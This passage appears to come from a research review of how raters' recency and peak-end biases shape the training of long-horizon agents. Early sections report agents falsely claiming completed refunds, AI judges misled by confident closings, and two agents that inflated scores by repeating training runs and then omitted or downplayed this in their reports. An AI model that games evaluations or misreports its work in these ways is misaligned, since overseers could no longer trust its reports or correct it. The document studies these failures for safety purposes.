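Agents on long tasks usually finish by telling the user what they have done, and a busy rater may read little else. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied how often agents claim success when they have failed. The data included 9,876 runs by eight families of AI models on simulated customer-service tasks. For example, an agent might say it had processed a refund when the company's database had no record of one.

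In airline and retail tasks, such false claims accounted for 45–48% of failures. In telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the state of their device, they accounted for 3%. The tasks differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that an independent check makes false claims much less common.

Advani also tested how well five AI models could judge whether agents had succeeded. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no combination of judge and instructions did better than 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident claims of completion raised the scores the judges gave, whether or not the claims were true. A much simpler program that counted words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Training an agent against the AI judges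 would therefore risk rewarding it for confidently claiming completion when it had not finished the task.

In another set of tasks, the judges saw only lists of the agents' actions, with no closing message, and still did barely better than guessing, so the ending didn't cause all their mistakes. They seemed to treat a lot of activity as a sign of success. Advani notes that Cao and colleagues used AI judges for part of their analysis, so similar errors could affect their count of hidden violations.

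*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes overstated reports after much longer work. The study, done for the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

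Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their work records show they recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also overstated how original their methods were. The reviewers had to check the underlying work before they could judge either report.

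This test resembles the long tasks that worry designers more closely than a short conversation about a refund does. But neither this test nor Advani's shows that end-weighted ratings caused the false claims. Models could overstate their results because of other parts of their training, or because they misunderstood what they had done. A rater who relied on the final report would still reward the overstatement.

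### One large harm in a good run

Removing raters' biases can also produce a worse agent, particularly if the raters were right to react strongly to a terrible moment. Suppose one run earns 1 on each of 99 steps and −60 on one harmful step, for a total of 39. A quiet run earns 0.35 on each of its 100 steps, for a total of 35. Because the harmful run has the higher total, the standard preference model predicts that a rater will choose it 98% of the time. But a rater who weights the harm at more than about 1.07 times its stated value will prefer the quiet run.

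If the designer removes this extra weight, the agent will cause 60 points of harm to get many small gains. That may be a mistake if the harm can't be undone. When an agent deletes an archive, the −60 might cover only the moment of deletion and leave out the harm people suffer later from its loss. If the deletion comes halfway through the run, a further loss of just 0.08 on each remaining step cancels the harmful run's lead. A rater who takes this into account is forecasting later harm rather than showing salience bias.

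Saving ninety-nine people a minute each may also not make up for one person losing their only family photographs. Simply adding up gains and losses assumes that enough small benefits can always outweigh a large harm. A rater who rejects that assumption may not have a bias that needs correcting.

Even a designer who accepts the assumption can easily misjudge the harm, because serious accidents are rare and provide few ratings to learn from. Suppose the harm should subtract 70 points from a run's total, and raters weight it correctly. If the designer wrongly thinks raters exaggerate it by a sixth, the corrected model will subtract only 60. A run that includes the harm and has a true total of 29 will then score 39, and the agent will choose it over a harmless run that totals 35.

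Keeping the salience bias is an unreliable safeguard, though. It depends on how striking the harm looks, and some irreversible harms, such as leaking a password, aren't striking. Recency bias can also make raters discount harm that comes early. A rater who weights the 100 steps with γ = 0.9 and has no salience bias will prefer the quiet run only if the harm comes in the last 22 steps. The designer would do better to identify the actions that can't be undone and require a person's approval for them. The agent would then be less likely to do irreversible harm, whatever weight its rewards gave to striking moments.

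### Corrections that fail as runs get longer

A designer who models the bias estimates the value of an early event in a long run by, in effect, dividing by a very small weight. If raters' true γ is 0.95 and the designer assumes 0.9, the correction will make harm at step 5 of a 50-step run seem about 11 times as bad as it is, and harm at step 5 of a 500-step run more than 400 billion times as bad. Fitting one reward to harms at many points in many runs would prevent such extreme values, but ratings of early harms would still push the estimate in the wrong direction.

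Knowing γ exactly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose raters compare two 50-step runs that are identical except that one includes 10 points of harm at step 5. With γ = 0.9, the logistic rule predicts that they will pick the harmless run only 52% of the time. We would need about 4,100 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin flip. The simulated rater in Lee and colleagues' benchmark makes no random mistakes, so it would pick the harmless run every time, but its choices still wouldn't show how much better that run was.

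Lang and colleagues conclude that when raters see only part of a run, a designer who knows what they believe about the rest can sometimes work out how much they value everything that happened. Small errors in the designer's account of those beliefs then cause only small errors in the result. In other cases, different sets of values fit every answer equally well, and an agent trained on the wrong set can do arbitrarily badly. For long tasks, then, the designer may get better information by showing raters the early work separately than by trying to infer their opinion of it from a verdict on the whole run.

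Discarding labels that seem biased, as Horter and colleagues' judge does, can also remove many sound ones. Suppose recency changed the rater's choice in 10% of comparisons. If the judge flags 80% of these labels and 20% of the sound ones, 69% of the labels it flags will be sound. These false alarms would probably be concentrated in comparisons where one run ended dramatically, because those look most like cases of recency bias. The reward model would then lose much of its evidence about real disasters at the end of a run, so training would do less to teach the agent to avoid them.

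### Users who prefer the biased agent

A successful correction can make an agent less popular. In the example of effort saved for the end, the agent that works evenly for 50 steps is rated 9.9, and the agent that saves its effort is rated 16.2. Under the logistic rule, a recency-weighted user would prefer the saver more than 99% of the time. If the developer uses such comparisons to decide which agent to release, the bias will return even though the reward model no longer contains it.

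Before releasing an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. A developer that corrects for bias in training therefore also needs to test release candidates in ways that don't depend on the same kind of rating.

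Users won't always dislike the result. In the shopping study, people rated the more honest chatbot almost as highly as the other one right after their decision, and much higher than the other one once they knew the outcome. They could easily see the difference because they learned whether the product met their requirements. But a user may never find out that an agent worked carelessly for the first five hours. The developer may then have to explain what the better agent does differently, or accept lower ratings.

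### Learning that favours peaks and endings

A designer who wants an agent to maximise a plain sum of rewards needs a sound reward for each step, which automatic scores may not provide. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems that score robots' behaviour on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole runs well enough to choose between them. But the scores for individual moments followed how far the run had progressed more closely than whether the robot had achieved its task. A score that rises with time would keep rising after a robot knocked over a cup it had just put in place. Adding up such scores gives extra weight to late steps even if no rater was biased.

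Even when rewards are correct, the learning algorithm can distort their relative importance. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate the value of two ten-step paths. The steady path gave a reward of 2 on every step. The peaked path gave 10 on the third step, 6 on the last and nothing on the other steps. With a standard discount factor of 0.95 per step, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81.

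The network learned by comparing its estimate at each step with the reward that followed plus its estimate for the next step. Such algorithms can use an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent situations, to apply the resulting correction to earlier estimates. A setting called λ (lambda) controls how far back the correction reaches, from one step at λ = 0 to the whole run at λ = 1. When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network learned to assign a higher value to the peaked path than to the steady one.

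Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the size of the corrections. A large reward causes a large error, and the basic training method they used changes the network in proportion to the error. Because the same connections help to estimate every situation, one large change can outweigh many small ones. The preference for the peak disappeared when they used RMSprop, a training method that scales each change relative to the recent size of such changes. They suggest that the human peak–end rule might arise in a similar way, but did not test this on people.

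The peak's position may also have mattered. In their training formula, the weight on each step's error is multiplied by λ from one step to the next. With λ = 0.3, an error on the tenth step has about 0.002% of the weight of one on the first. The network may therefore have learned about the large reward on the third step while largely missing the steady path's later rewards. Moving the peak to the end would help show whether its size or its early position caused the effect.

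The experiment was much simpler than a real long-horizon agent. The network had only 16 hidden units, and it estimated the value of paths without choosing between them. Developers usually train large language models with methods that, like RMSprop, adjust for the size of recent changes, so this distortion may be rare in practice. The result is still a reason to test the whole training process on runs whose true totals are known, instead of checking only the reward model.

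Recency bias can also enter when an algorithm divides credit among an agent's steps. *ATTNSR* (2026) addresses this for language-model agents that receive a reward only at the end of a task. Its method uses the model's attention, which controls how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text when producing the next. Starting from the last step, the algorithm traces which earlier steps the model drew on, directly or through other steps. It then divides a small extra reward among them, positive if the run did better than the recent average and negative if worse.

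To offset a preference for recent steps, the algorithm lowers the share of those near the end. Before the shares are scaled to add up to 1, each step's share in one layer of the network is proportional to

e^(A − 0.25·D)

Here A measures how much later steps drew on the step, and D measures how close the step is to the end. Both are in standard deviations from the run's average. A step one standard deviation closer to the end than average gets about 22% less credit than an equally relevant step at the average distance.

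The researchers tested the method on simulated household tasks described in text. They compared it with two versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One used only the final reward, and the other gave steadily more credit to later steps. The table shows the percentage of 274 new tasks that each agent solved after each pass through the training data.

| Training method | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
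| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final reward only | 36.5 | 69.3 | 89.4 | 91.2 |
| More credit for later steps | 43.4 | 59.9 | 79.2 | 92.3 |
| Attention-based credit | 37.6 | 70.4 | 91.2 | 97.1 |

Giving more credit to later steps helped at first, but the agent trained this way then fell behind for two passes and finished only 1.1 points ahead of the agent trained on the final reward alone. The agent trained with attention-based credit finished 5.8 points ahead. Its gain was smaller on simulated science tasks and not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several benchmarks. There was no clear gain on online shopping tasks, which needed fewer steps.

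The researchers trained each agent only once, so another run could give somewhat different results. Besides treating recency differently from *ATTNSR*, the version that favoured later steps ignored attention and didn't reduce the extra reward when the attention pattern was unclear. Training the attention-based method with the 0.25 in its formula set to zero would show how much the recency correction contributes.
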